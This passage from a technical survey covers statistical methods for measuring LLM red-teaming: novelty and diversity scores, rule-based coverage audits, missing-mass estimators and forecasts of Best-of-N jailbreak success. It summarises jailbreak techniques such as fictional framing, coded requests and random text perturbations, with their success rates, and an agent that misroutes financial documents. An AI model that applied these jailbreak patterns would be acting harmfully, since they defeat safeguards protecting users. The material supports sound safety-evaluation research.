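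Several methods try to remove the topic before measuring. Song and colleagues delete the part of the embedding that identifies the request, Damianakis and Psounis replace the attacker's goal with a placeholder, and *PersonaTeaming* (2025) subtracts the embedding of the seed prompt. These corrections help, but a different setting can still be mistaken for a different technique. In an experiment in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), encouraging an attacker to vary its wording modestly raised the diversity of words and embeddings. Its prompts were now framed as documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but they all still hid the harmful request in an innocent fictional or professional scenario.

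Average distance also increases little with additional techniques once there are several. If 100 prompts form ten tight groups that have nothing in common, their average distance is 0.91, and with twenty such groups it is only 0.96. The Vendi score, which Damianakis and Psounis also report, estimates the effective number of distinct prompts, and in this example it doubles from 10 to 20. It is exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of prompts. The score still depends on how well the embedding separates distinct prompts.

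### Novelty relative to known attacks

Novelty measures compare a prompt with attacks that people already know. A simple version is

novelty(x) = 1 − maxₐ cos(x, a)

where a ranges over the embeddings in a library of known attacks. Wei and colleagues measure distance from their own starting prompts and from public benchmarks, and classed 12 of their 47 vulnerabilities as novel. When they dropped the requirement for diverse prompts, the total fell only to 39, but the number of novel ones halved to 6. Novelty can therefore reveal a repetitive search that still finds plenty of failures.

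The novelty score depends on the library of known attacks. If the nearest known attack has a similarity of 0.6, the novelty is 0.4. If someone then publishes an attack with a similarity of 0.9, the novelty drops to 0.1, although neither the prompt nor the target model has changed. A high score also does not show that the test tried the older attacks, some of which may still work.

Counting unique attacks requires a similarity cutoff, above which two prompts count as the same attack. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses 0.75. With the embedding model in Song and colleagues' example, pairs of prompts with the same request and strategy averaged 0.72, so this cutoff would count a typical pair as two unique attacks. It may work better with other embedding models, but a tester would have to check.

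### Rule resistance

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, avoid comparing wording. Their program, SafeAudit, treats a failure as new if the rules that would prevent the known failures do not prevent it. They use it to audit existing safety benchmarks for AI agents, in these steps:

1. Take a benchmark's test cases for one environment, such as an email assistant. For each case, a language model writes a rule starting with MUST or MUST NOT that prevents the unsafe behaviour when added to the agent's system prompt.
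2. A program selects a small set of rules that together deal with all the cases, and people remove duplicates. This left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
3. A generator describes 25 ways in which a sequence of tool calls could go wrong, then writes 20 new test cases for each.
4. The program adds the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time. After each addition, it reruns the cases that are still unsafe and removes any that the judge now considers safe.
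5. The uncovered rate is the number of cases still unsafe after the last rule, divided by all 500.

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered, based on 3 benchmarks and 12 environments. Across the 36 pairings of environment and agent, the share of new cases that remained unsafe ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% and averaged 31%, although 17 of the 36 rates were below 20%. In one benchmark's email environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 282 of 500 new cases (56.4%) remained unsafe.

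The uncovered rate depends on the generator and the agent as well as the benchmark, so it does not measure the share of all unsafe situations that a benchmark misses. Chen and colleagues told their generator to discard failures that simple rules would easily block, which raises the rate. Two other generators gave rates of 31.8% and 40.0% in the same email environment. A better agent can also make a benchmark look more complete. With GPT-5, the rate for email was only 9.8%, probably because a stronger model can apply a rule to situations that the rule does not mention.

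SafeAudit tests how agents use tools, not whether they refuse. In one of its examples, a user with no harmful intent asks an assistant to forward financial documents to the head of billing. The assistant has no reason to refuse, but its search finds both an employee and an outside contractor, and it sends the documents to the contractor.

Grouping failures by what prevents them could also work for refusals. A tester would write rules based on the variants that had worked, such as one telling the model to judge a story by the practical help it contains, then give the model those rules and count how many new variants still worked. If the model refused every prompt in the original test, the tester would have no failures to write rules from. The tester would also need to check that the model still answered harmless requests, as Chen and colleagues did for ordinary tasks, because a rule to refuse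 everything would appear to cover every attack. Many adversarial prompts try to make a model disregard its instructions, so a variant that still works may have overridden a rule that covers it rather than revealed a kind of failure the rules missed.

### Whether one prompt can stand for its cell

A grid cell counts as covered once it contains one test prompt. If that prompt produces a failure, the tester knows that the cell contains a failure, but if the model refuses, the tester has to assume that it would also refuse the other prompts in the cell to conclude that the cell has no failures.

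*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested this assumption on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The study started with 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, including requests for ransomware notes and malicious code. It then tested 25 variants of each prompt, such as ones that gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But for 27.7% of the GPT-4o prompts and 31.8% of the GPT-4.1 prompts, the model partly or fully complied with at least one variant.

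GPT-4o failed on 71 variants of 18 prompts, or about four in every 25 variants of those prompts. A tester who tried one random variant of each of the 65 prompts would expect about three failures and would miss most of the 18 prompts with a weakness nearby. Failures depended much more on the content requested than on the style of rewording. Requests for ransomware text produced failures 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never did on either model.

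The study sent each variant only once, so some of the changes may come from randomness in the responses rather than the wording. Some variants also asked for a more general description than the original, so a partial answer may have been reasonable. Still, in most of the failures the model complied fully. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that models are similarly inconsistent with harmless requests, accepting one phrasing and refusing a close paraphrase.

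The settings of an attack matter as well. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that teaches the target model a made-up code and then sends the request in it. They tried 36 settings on 100 harmful requests. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average setting succeeded on 2.7% of requests and the best on 17%, but 43% of requests failed under at least one setting. They call this last figure union coverage:

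UC = (number of requests that fail under at least one setting) / (number of requests)

Union coverage doesn't separate the effect of using 36 settings from the effect of making 36 attempts, and repeating the best setting 36 times might have produced some of the same gain. Even so, a grid that had one cell for "coded requests" and tested it with only one setting would usually have made the model look much safer than it was.

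The rarer failures are within a cell, the more prompts it needs. If 16% of its prompts would produce a failure, as with the variants of GPT-4o's unstable prompts, a tester needs 18 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding one. If 10,000 independent prompts, spread evenly over a grid of 108 cells, produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% for the whole mixture but about 3.2% for any single cell, which has only 92 or 93 prompts. A bound that holds for all 108 cells at once is about 8%.

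### The comparison with software testing

Software testers measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. A program that calculates 100/(x − 7) has full statement coverage after one passing test with x = 1, but it still crashes when x = 7, so full coverage does not show that a program has no faults. Low coverage is more informative, because tests cannot find a fault in a statement they never run. Similarly, red-teaming cannot have found a failure in a cell of the refusal grid from which no prompts were tested.

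Combinatorial testing is used for programs with too many settings to try every combination. It commonly covers every pair of values instead. Li and colleagues' four dimensions (risk, strategy, stage and file) have 1,080 combinations, but 108 well-chosen cases can include every pair of values from any two dimensions. Those cases would catch any fault that always occurs when two particular values appear together, but could miss one that requires three. Refusal failures rarely occur so consistently. Heverin's models refused most variants of even those prompts that sometimes produced a failure, so a case with the right pair of values could easily miss the failure.

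The denominators differ too. A program has a definite set of statements, whereas people write the list of attack techniques and extend it as they discover more. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their denominator will grow. If researchers describe new techniques, a model's technique coverage could fall from 100% to 90% without any change to the test.

A language model's internal activity may be the closest equivalent to the program statements counted in code coverage. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) applied coverage measures designed for smaller neural networks and found that ordinary and jailbreak prompts produced significantly different neuron coverage. *RACC* (2026) instead measures coverage of the internal representations related to safety. On one dataset, jailbreak attacks raised one of its scores by 27% on average, about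 twice the gain from a comparison set of prompts. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, which outside testers of proprietary models usually lack. The results show that the scores respond to attacks, but not that a test with a high score leaves few failures undiscovered. To show that, researchers would have to search separately for the failures missed by tests with different scores.

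## Estimating the failure types not yet found

Coverage measures compare a test with an existing list of failure types, so they cannot count types missing from the list. Another approach estimates the missing types from the test's results alone. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 insects in a forest. If every species in the catch appears dozens of times, the next insect will probably belong to one of them, but if half the species appear only once, the forest probably holds many species the ecologist has not caught.

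The missing mass is the probability that the next observation belongs to a type not seen before. In a refusal test, it is the probability that the next prompt produces a new type of failure, where a type is a group of failures taken to share one cause. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the software testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, credits a formula for estimating the missing mass to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

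### The Good-Turing and Chao estimates

Suppose a fixed generator draws n independent prompts, and each prompt has probability pᵢ of producing failure type i. Type i stays unseen through all n prompts with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected missing mass is

E[M] = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^n

Nobody knows the pᵢ, or even how many types there are. But type i appears exactly once with probability n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, adding these probabilities and dividing by n gives

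E[f₁]/n = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The expected value of f₁/n equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 prompts. One prompt makes little difference to a large test, so f₁/n is also a good estimate of the missing mass after n prompts. Intuitively, if a tester removes one of the n prompts at random, the chance that it showed a failure type found nowhere else in the test is exactly f₁/n.

Refusals count towards n but not towards f₁. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses this form of the estimate, counting only "interesting" items as discoveries.

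Estimating how many types exist is harder. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound,

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of types seen and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. To see where it comes from, let λᵢ = npᵢ be the number of times type i should appear on average. A rare type appears zero, one or two times with probabilities close to e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. Summing over types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen types), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

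(Σᵢ λᵢe^(−λᵢ))² ≤ (Σᵢ e^(−λᵢ)) (Σᵢ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ))

which means that E[f₁]² ≤ E[f₀] × 2E[f₂], so on average there are at least about f₁²/(2f₂) unseen types. The two sides are equal only if all the types are equally likely.

Suppose 5,000 prompts produce 40 failure types, 12 of them once and 8 twice. The missing mass is about 12/5,000, or 0.24%, so the tester can expect to send about 400 more prompts before seeing a new type. The Chao estimate adds 144/16 = 9 unseen types to the 40, for a total of at least about 49.

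The true total could be far higher. If the model also had 1,000 failure types that each occurred once in 10 million prompts, most tests of this size would find none of them, and the estimate would still be about 49. Together those types would add only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass. A tester can therefore estimate reasonably well how often new types will appear without knowing how many there are.

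### How far off the estimate could be

The Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, is very slightly too high on average. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, write the expected missing mass as a series whose first term is f₁/n. In the example, the next term lowers the estimate by 0.00006 percentage points.

Chance variation matters much more. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large n the average squared error is approximately

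(1/n) [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

For the example, this gives a standard error of 0.11 percentage points and a rough 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.45%. Lee and Böhme used an evolutionary search to find estimators whose average squared error was about 20% lower. That reduction would narrow the interval by only a tenth.

That interval is an approximation, and it relies on just 12 types seen once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution and any sample size. With probability at least 1 − γ,

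|M − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 5,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 7.2 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 7.4%. A sharper analysis could tighten this bound somewhat, but *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. Such a guarantee therefore requires some assumption about how the rare types are distributed.

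A tester who can run a second batch of prompts can avoid the problem. Once the first batch has fixed the list of known types, each new prompt either shows an unlisted type or does not, so the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval applies. If 12 of 5,000 new prompts show unlisted types, the missing mass after the first batch was between 0.12% and 0.42%, with 95% confidence.

If a test finds no failures, f₁ is zero, and so are the Good-Turing estimate and its standard error. The McAllester-Ortiz bound is 7.2%, but binomial statistics give a much tighter one. Since no type has appeared yet, any failure would be of a new type, so the missing mass equals the failure rate and the binomial zero-failure bound applies. For 5,000 prompts, that bound is 0.06%.

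### Residual risk in software testing

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats these inputs as an ecologist treats captured animals, with the program's behaviours as the species. In the main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week. A species was a path through the library's code, together with whether the input caused a crash.

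After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths but no crashes. It had followed 447 of those paths exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would show a new species was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Any crash would be a new species, so a crash cannot be more likely than a new species. Böhme therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk, the probability that the next input exposes a fault when none has appeared.

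If the inputs had been independent draws from one distribution, the rule of three would have given a much lower bound, about 0.05 in a million. Counting harmless species is therefore unnecessary when inputs from a fixed generator have caused no failures. It makes more sense for a fuzzer like AFL, which keeps and mutates the inputs that reached new code. The rule of three doesn't apply there, because later inputs come from a different distribution.

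The Chao estimate was unstable in the same run. It was about 6,370 total paths after 12 hours, about 5,200 after 24 hours, and 5,408 at the end of the week, when AFL had found 5,392. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a lower bound. That bound holds for the average estimate under a fixed distribution, so the estimate from a single run can exceed the true total by chance or because the search changes over time.

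Böhme limits the guarantee to inputs that the fuzzer can generate and faults that the crash detector can recognise. If a fault needs a larger file than the fuzzer produces, the estimated risk excludes it, even if someone else could trigger it easily. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore describes residual risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a no more efficient fuzzer finds something the tester missed.

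One input can also show several new types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of a program and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Their estimator instead counts the inputs that run at least one such piece. Here there are 3, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. Refusal tests need the same correction if one prompt can count towards two failure types, for example by combining role play with a false claim of authority.

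### When the tester learns as it goes

The estimates assume that each type's probability stays the same throughout the test. Böhme (2018) ran AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours at a time, and found the estimates reasonably accurate even though AFL violates this assumption by learning as it runs. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the true risk for fuzzers that learn. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may need a test orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down to that level.

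They call the cause adaptive bias. A fuzzer that learns becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs, but f₁/n averages over the whole run, including the early part when the fuzzer was less likely to find it. They propose two new classes of estimators to deal with this.

Another proposal is to wait until f₁ equals f₂ before trusting an estimate of the number of types. If all types are equally likely, the number of unseen types is at most f₁ from then on. The example with 12 types seen once and 8 seen twice would not yet meet this criterion. Real types are not equally likely, and Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for testing whether the rule still works, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They intend to compare learning fuzzers with purely random ones, and to use artificial programs whose number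 of reachable pieces of code is known.

Generators of adversarial prompts can also go wrong by narrowing their search. Suppose that, after the 5,000 prompts in the example, the generator uses another 45,000 to repeat its most successful technique. If f₁ stays at 12, the estimated missing mass falls from 0.24% to 0.024%. The narrowed generator now rarely finds new types, but the target model is no safer, and the original generator would still find a new type about once in 400 prompts.

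Generators rewarded for success often narrow in this way. To get a valid estimate, the tester has to stop training the generator and then draw a fresh sample, as when estimating a failure rate.

### Blind-spot mass

A type that has appeared once or twice may still be too rare for a developer to study or fix reliably. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the missing mass to cover such types. They define

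B(τ) = Σₓ P(x) 1[N(x) < τ]

where x is a situation that a machine-learning system may meet, P(x) is its probability, N(x) is how often it appeared in the data, and τ is the number of appearances needed for adequate support. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. For a higher threshold, Good-Turing theory gives the estimate

B(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ) / n

In the example of 40 failure types, B(2) is (12 + 16)/5,000, or 0.56%. This is the estimated chance that the next prompt triggers a failure type that appeared at most once in the test.

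Pal and colleagues studied wearable activity-recognition sensors and the records of 275 hospital admissions. They report that in both, about 95% of the probability belonged to situations that appeared fewer than five times. They conclude that blind-spot mass is a general measure of gaps in coverage, since the result held in two unrelated fields.

The 95% figure depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the situations. One of their two sensor datasets has 1,533 recordings. Sorting these by activity gave 14 situations, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With 78 situations, those with fewer than five recordings could account for at most 312 of the 1,533, or about 20%. Pal and colleagues reached 95% with a still finer division, meant to imitate real-world use. The hospital result also comes from a small sample spread over many diagnosis codes, so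 the two fields may agree only because both divisions were very fine for the amount of data.

The calculation also has problems. Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good-Turing estimate, but they computed their results with N(x)/n in place of P(x). This gives every unseen situation a probability of zero, so B(1) would always be zero. The recordings are also not independent, because they are five-second windows from two people and each window overlaps the next by half.

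### What a refusal test would need

No published refusal test appears to give a Good-Turing or Chao estimate of the failure types it missed. Wei and colleagues report six measures, including the number of unique vulnerabilities found per unit of time, but none estimates the vulnerabilities not yet found. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) comes closer by plotting the probability of finding a first successful attack within a given number of strategies, but these curves do not estimate how many other failure types remain.

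There are related uses with language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt can have. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) uses similar methods to estimate how many of the brands and websites in a model's answers fewer queries would have found. Mathematically, the methods could also be applied to refusals, but the data would have to meet several conditions.

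The tester has to decide which failures belong to the same type, whether by clustering, a grid or hand labels. Suppose the 5,000 prompts in the example produced 300 failures. If all 300 count as one type, f₁ is zero and so is the estimated missing mass. If each counts as its own type, f₁ is 300 and the estimate is 6%, the same as the overall failure rate. In that second case f₂ is zero, so the Chao estimate uses the formula S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which gives about 45,000 types.

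Neither extreme is sensible, but many groupings in between are reasonable. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which sorts attacks on language models into a taxonomy with 507 end categories, calls its main divisions "design choices, not natural kinds". A tester should therefore choose the grouping before seeing the results. It would also help to report the estimate under a coarser and a finer grouping.

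Labelling errors distort the estimate most among types seen only once. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, 5,000 prompts produce about 50 false alarms. If 25 of these each look like a new type, f₁ rises from 12 to 37 and the estimated missing mass rises from 0.24% to 0.74%. A person can check all 37 responses in an afternoon. Failure types that the judge always misses are harder to deal with because they never enter the counts.

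Related prompts make the estimate too low. Suppose the 5,000 prompts are 20 variants of each of 250 seed requests, and one failure type occurs on ten variants of a single request. The tester counts it ten times, so it looks common, although a different selection of seed requests would probably have missed it. Counting each type once per seed request fixes this. If 10 types each occur with only one of the 250 requests, the 20 variants of a new seed request should reveal about 10/250 = 0.04 new types on average.

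*STADS* also requires the same input to produce the same behaviour every time, unless the source of randomness counts as part of the input. For a language model, each draw must therefore be a prompt paired with one response. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, produced no failures in five attempts at each of 4,923 prompts, but later attempts produced a failure on 790 of them (16%). An estimate from single responses measures how often new failure types appear when the model answers each new prompt once, and users who retry may meet them more often.

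A failure type adds nothing to the missing mass if the generator never writes prompts for it. If the generator writes only in English, for example, the estimate can be accurate for that generator and still miss every failure that occurs only in other languages. Using several generators helps, and the 2012 paper on optimal discovery offers a way to divide the prompts between them. Its algorithm estimates separately for each source the chance that the next request will produce something new.

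Two generators also allow capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals. If one generator finds 30 types, another finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. This assumes that appearing on one list makes a type no more likely to appear on the other. Generators that learned from the same published attacks will tend to find the same types, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete records of what AI agents did. It cites a study that uses the method to estimate how complete language models' security audits of web applications are. That use is close to red-teaming, except that the models are the auditors rather than the targets.

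Finally, the tester needs to know how often each type occurred, but many red-teaming programs discard this information. Perez and colleagues kept one copy of each question, and Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell. If the log in the example had kept only the first failure of each type, all 40 types would appear to have occurred once. The estimated missing mass would be 0.8% instead of 0.24%, and the Chao estimate would be 820 types instead of 49. Testers can still remove duplicates before using the prompts as training data, as long as they first record the type of every failure and the total number of prompts sent.

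## Forecasting failures over more prompts and more attempts

A developer who has tested a thousand prompts usually wants to predict failures at a much larger scale. After a launch, many users may send a million prompts of the kind the test sampled, or one user may try the same request ten thousand times. Each case has its own forecasting method, but both methods fit a curve to the results of a small test and extend it. A forecast can be much more informative than the upper bound from a test with no failures, but it depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape, while the bound holds whatever the distribution of failures looks like.

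### From a few prompts to many

If a tester sends each prompt once and sees only refusals, all the prompts look equally safe. In fact one might produce a failure once in a thousand tries and another once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a much larger sample:

1. Draw some test prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
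2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = u − vψ.
4. To forecast for n prompts, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line, and convert it back into a probability.

The last step works because the highest of n scores should be at about the level that one prompt in n exceeds. The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so the fitted line can continue indefinitely without giving a probability above 1.

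Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line on which the top 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 100,000. Between those two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, which is five-sixths of its value. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls to five-sixths of its value again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst prompt is about 1 in 15,000 among 10,000 prompts, 1 in 3,000 among 100,000, and 1 in 780 among a million.

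Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns, and the one called the Gumbel distribution gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly because they see drawing more prompts as analogous to training a model for longer, which lowers its error along a predictable curve. The analogy is a reasonable motivation but doesn't prove that the Gumbel is the right choice, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

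### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 prompts about each. They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The method used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

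Measuring a probability of one in a billion by sampling would take billions of responses. For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would answer with one fixed harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass, using the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and works even for very small values. But the result is much smaller than the probability of a harmful answer, because the model could give the same information in many other words.

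The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, using the mean and spread of all the scores, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Ordinary prompts determine that fit, but they are poor predictors of the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

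The average miss was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the log-normal fit. If the factor of 50 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Using more test prompts reduced the average miss considerably, from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

A smaller experiment was closer to an ordinary refusal test. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and measured the share that contained a keyword from the harmful answer. The method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of about a factor of 3. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the method forecast this in 75% of cases.

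The result was better partly because the task was easier. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts, and the worst of these often had high probabilities. A response can also contain the keyword without giving useful instructions.

Sampling is least practical for the models that refuse most reliably. The fit needs ten prompts with a measured probability above zero. If even the worst of 1,000 prompts fails once in 100,000 tries, 100 responses to each will probably contain no failures, leaving nothing to fit. The tester then needs either far more responses or access to the model's token probabilities.

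The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared two generators, one costing 10 to 100 times as much per prompt as the other, and used small samples to predict which would find the worse prompt for the same money. The prediction was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, the prediction was right 79% of the time.

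### How unlikely failures add up

The most dangerous prompt may contribute only a small part of the total risk. If users send n prompts once each, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the example above, the worst of a million prompts has a 0.13% chance of producing a failure. But the worst 1% of prompts, which the fitted line also describes, together have about a 6% chance of producing at least one. With ten million prompts, the worst prompt has a 0.4% chance and the worst 1% together have about a 46% chance. Blocking the worst prompts one by one would therefore prevent few failures. With a million prompts, blocking the ten worst would cut the expected number of failures by only about a tenth.

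Jones and colleagues call this total the aggregate risk, and found that it could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability. They used 1,000 test prompts to forecast it for up to 500,000 others. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20 with their method and more than 300 with the log-normal fit.

The log-normal fit did worst at forecasting how many prompts would routinely produce a failure, for instance more than half the time. It typically missed by a factor of several thousand, while the straight-line method missed by a factor of about six. Such prompts were too rare to appear in the tests used for either forecast, so a moderate error in the shape of the tail became an enormous error in the count.

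### From one attempt to many

Someone who wants one particular answer will send many versions of the same request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often this succeeds when an attacker makes only random changes to the text, such as scrambling letters and altering capitals. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had an ASR of 0.6% when asked once in plain words. With random changes, its ASR@N was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000.

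For most of the models, the results followed a power law,

−ln(ASR@N) = cN^(−a)

where c and a are constants for a given attack and target. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that a is about 0.28, and extending the curve gives an ASR of 88% at 100,000 attempts. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the result of the full run, they missed by 4.6 percentage points on average, counting similar attacks through images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

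Judging errors, rather than the target model, made some of these curves level off at high N. The program stopped working on a request once the judge flagged a response. If a person later rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though further attempts might have succeeded.

If each attempt at one request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests behave this way and showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty.

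Suppose half the requests succeed once in 10 attempts on average, a quarter once in 100, an eighth once in 1,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts, N, breaks most of one more group. The share of requests still unbroken therefore roughly halves each time, which makes it roughly proportional to N^(−0.3). Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a only if the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) near p = 0.

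This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data, with an ASR that rose faster than a power law. Every request succeeded within the attempts allowed, and no group of extremely difficult requests slowed the average's rise.

### SABER

The exponent a therefore depends on how many requests have success probabilities near zero, and a tester can estimate this from a modest number of attempts. SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, with density proportional to

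p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1)

Averaging (1 − p)^N, the chance that a request survives N attempts, over this distribution gives

1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. For large N, the right-hand side is approximately a constant times N^(−a). If the tester has already measured ASR@n, dividing one result by the other removes the constant:

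1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

Suppose 40% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts, and a is 0.3. At 10,000 attempts, the share of requests that still have not succeeded is 0.6 × (1/100)^0.3, or about 0.15, so the forecast ASR is 85%.

SABER estimates a and b by finding the values that make the observed number of successes on each request most probable. A cruder method treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then gets a probability of zero, although its true probability might be 1 in 500.

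Feng and colleagues tested SABER on three attacks, two target models and two judges, using 100 attempts at each of 159 requests to forecast ASR@1000. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points according to both the abstract and the 12 errors in the results table, although the introduction gives 1.25. The crude method had an average error of 12.04 points. SABER's largest error was 6 points, for a true rate of 88.6%.

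The crude method is easy to beat, and parts of SABER's formula had appeared in earlier work. Schaeffer and colleagues had derived the power law from a beta distribution. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had fitted a beta distribution to counts of successes, as SABER does. They compared it with the usual method, a straight line drawn through the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes. Fitting a line assumes that the points are independent measurements, although they all come from the same attempts, and it can forecast success rates above 100%. The beta fit came closest to the true rates on all three of their datasets, one of which was AdvBench. They also needed fewer attempts because they concentrated on the requests with the fewest successes, since the easy ones add little information about success rates at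 high N.

A one-attempt rate does not determine *a*. GPT-6.2 Astra's published rate for chemical weapons requests is 1.4%. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution with that average, the exact formula gives the following rates.

| Exponent a | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 24% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 41% | 84% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 59% | 99% |

A small a means slow growth, because many requests are then extremely hard to break. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when a is small, which contradicts their own formula.)

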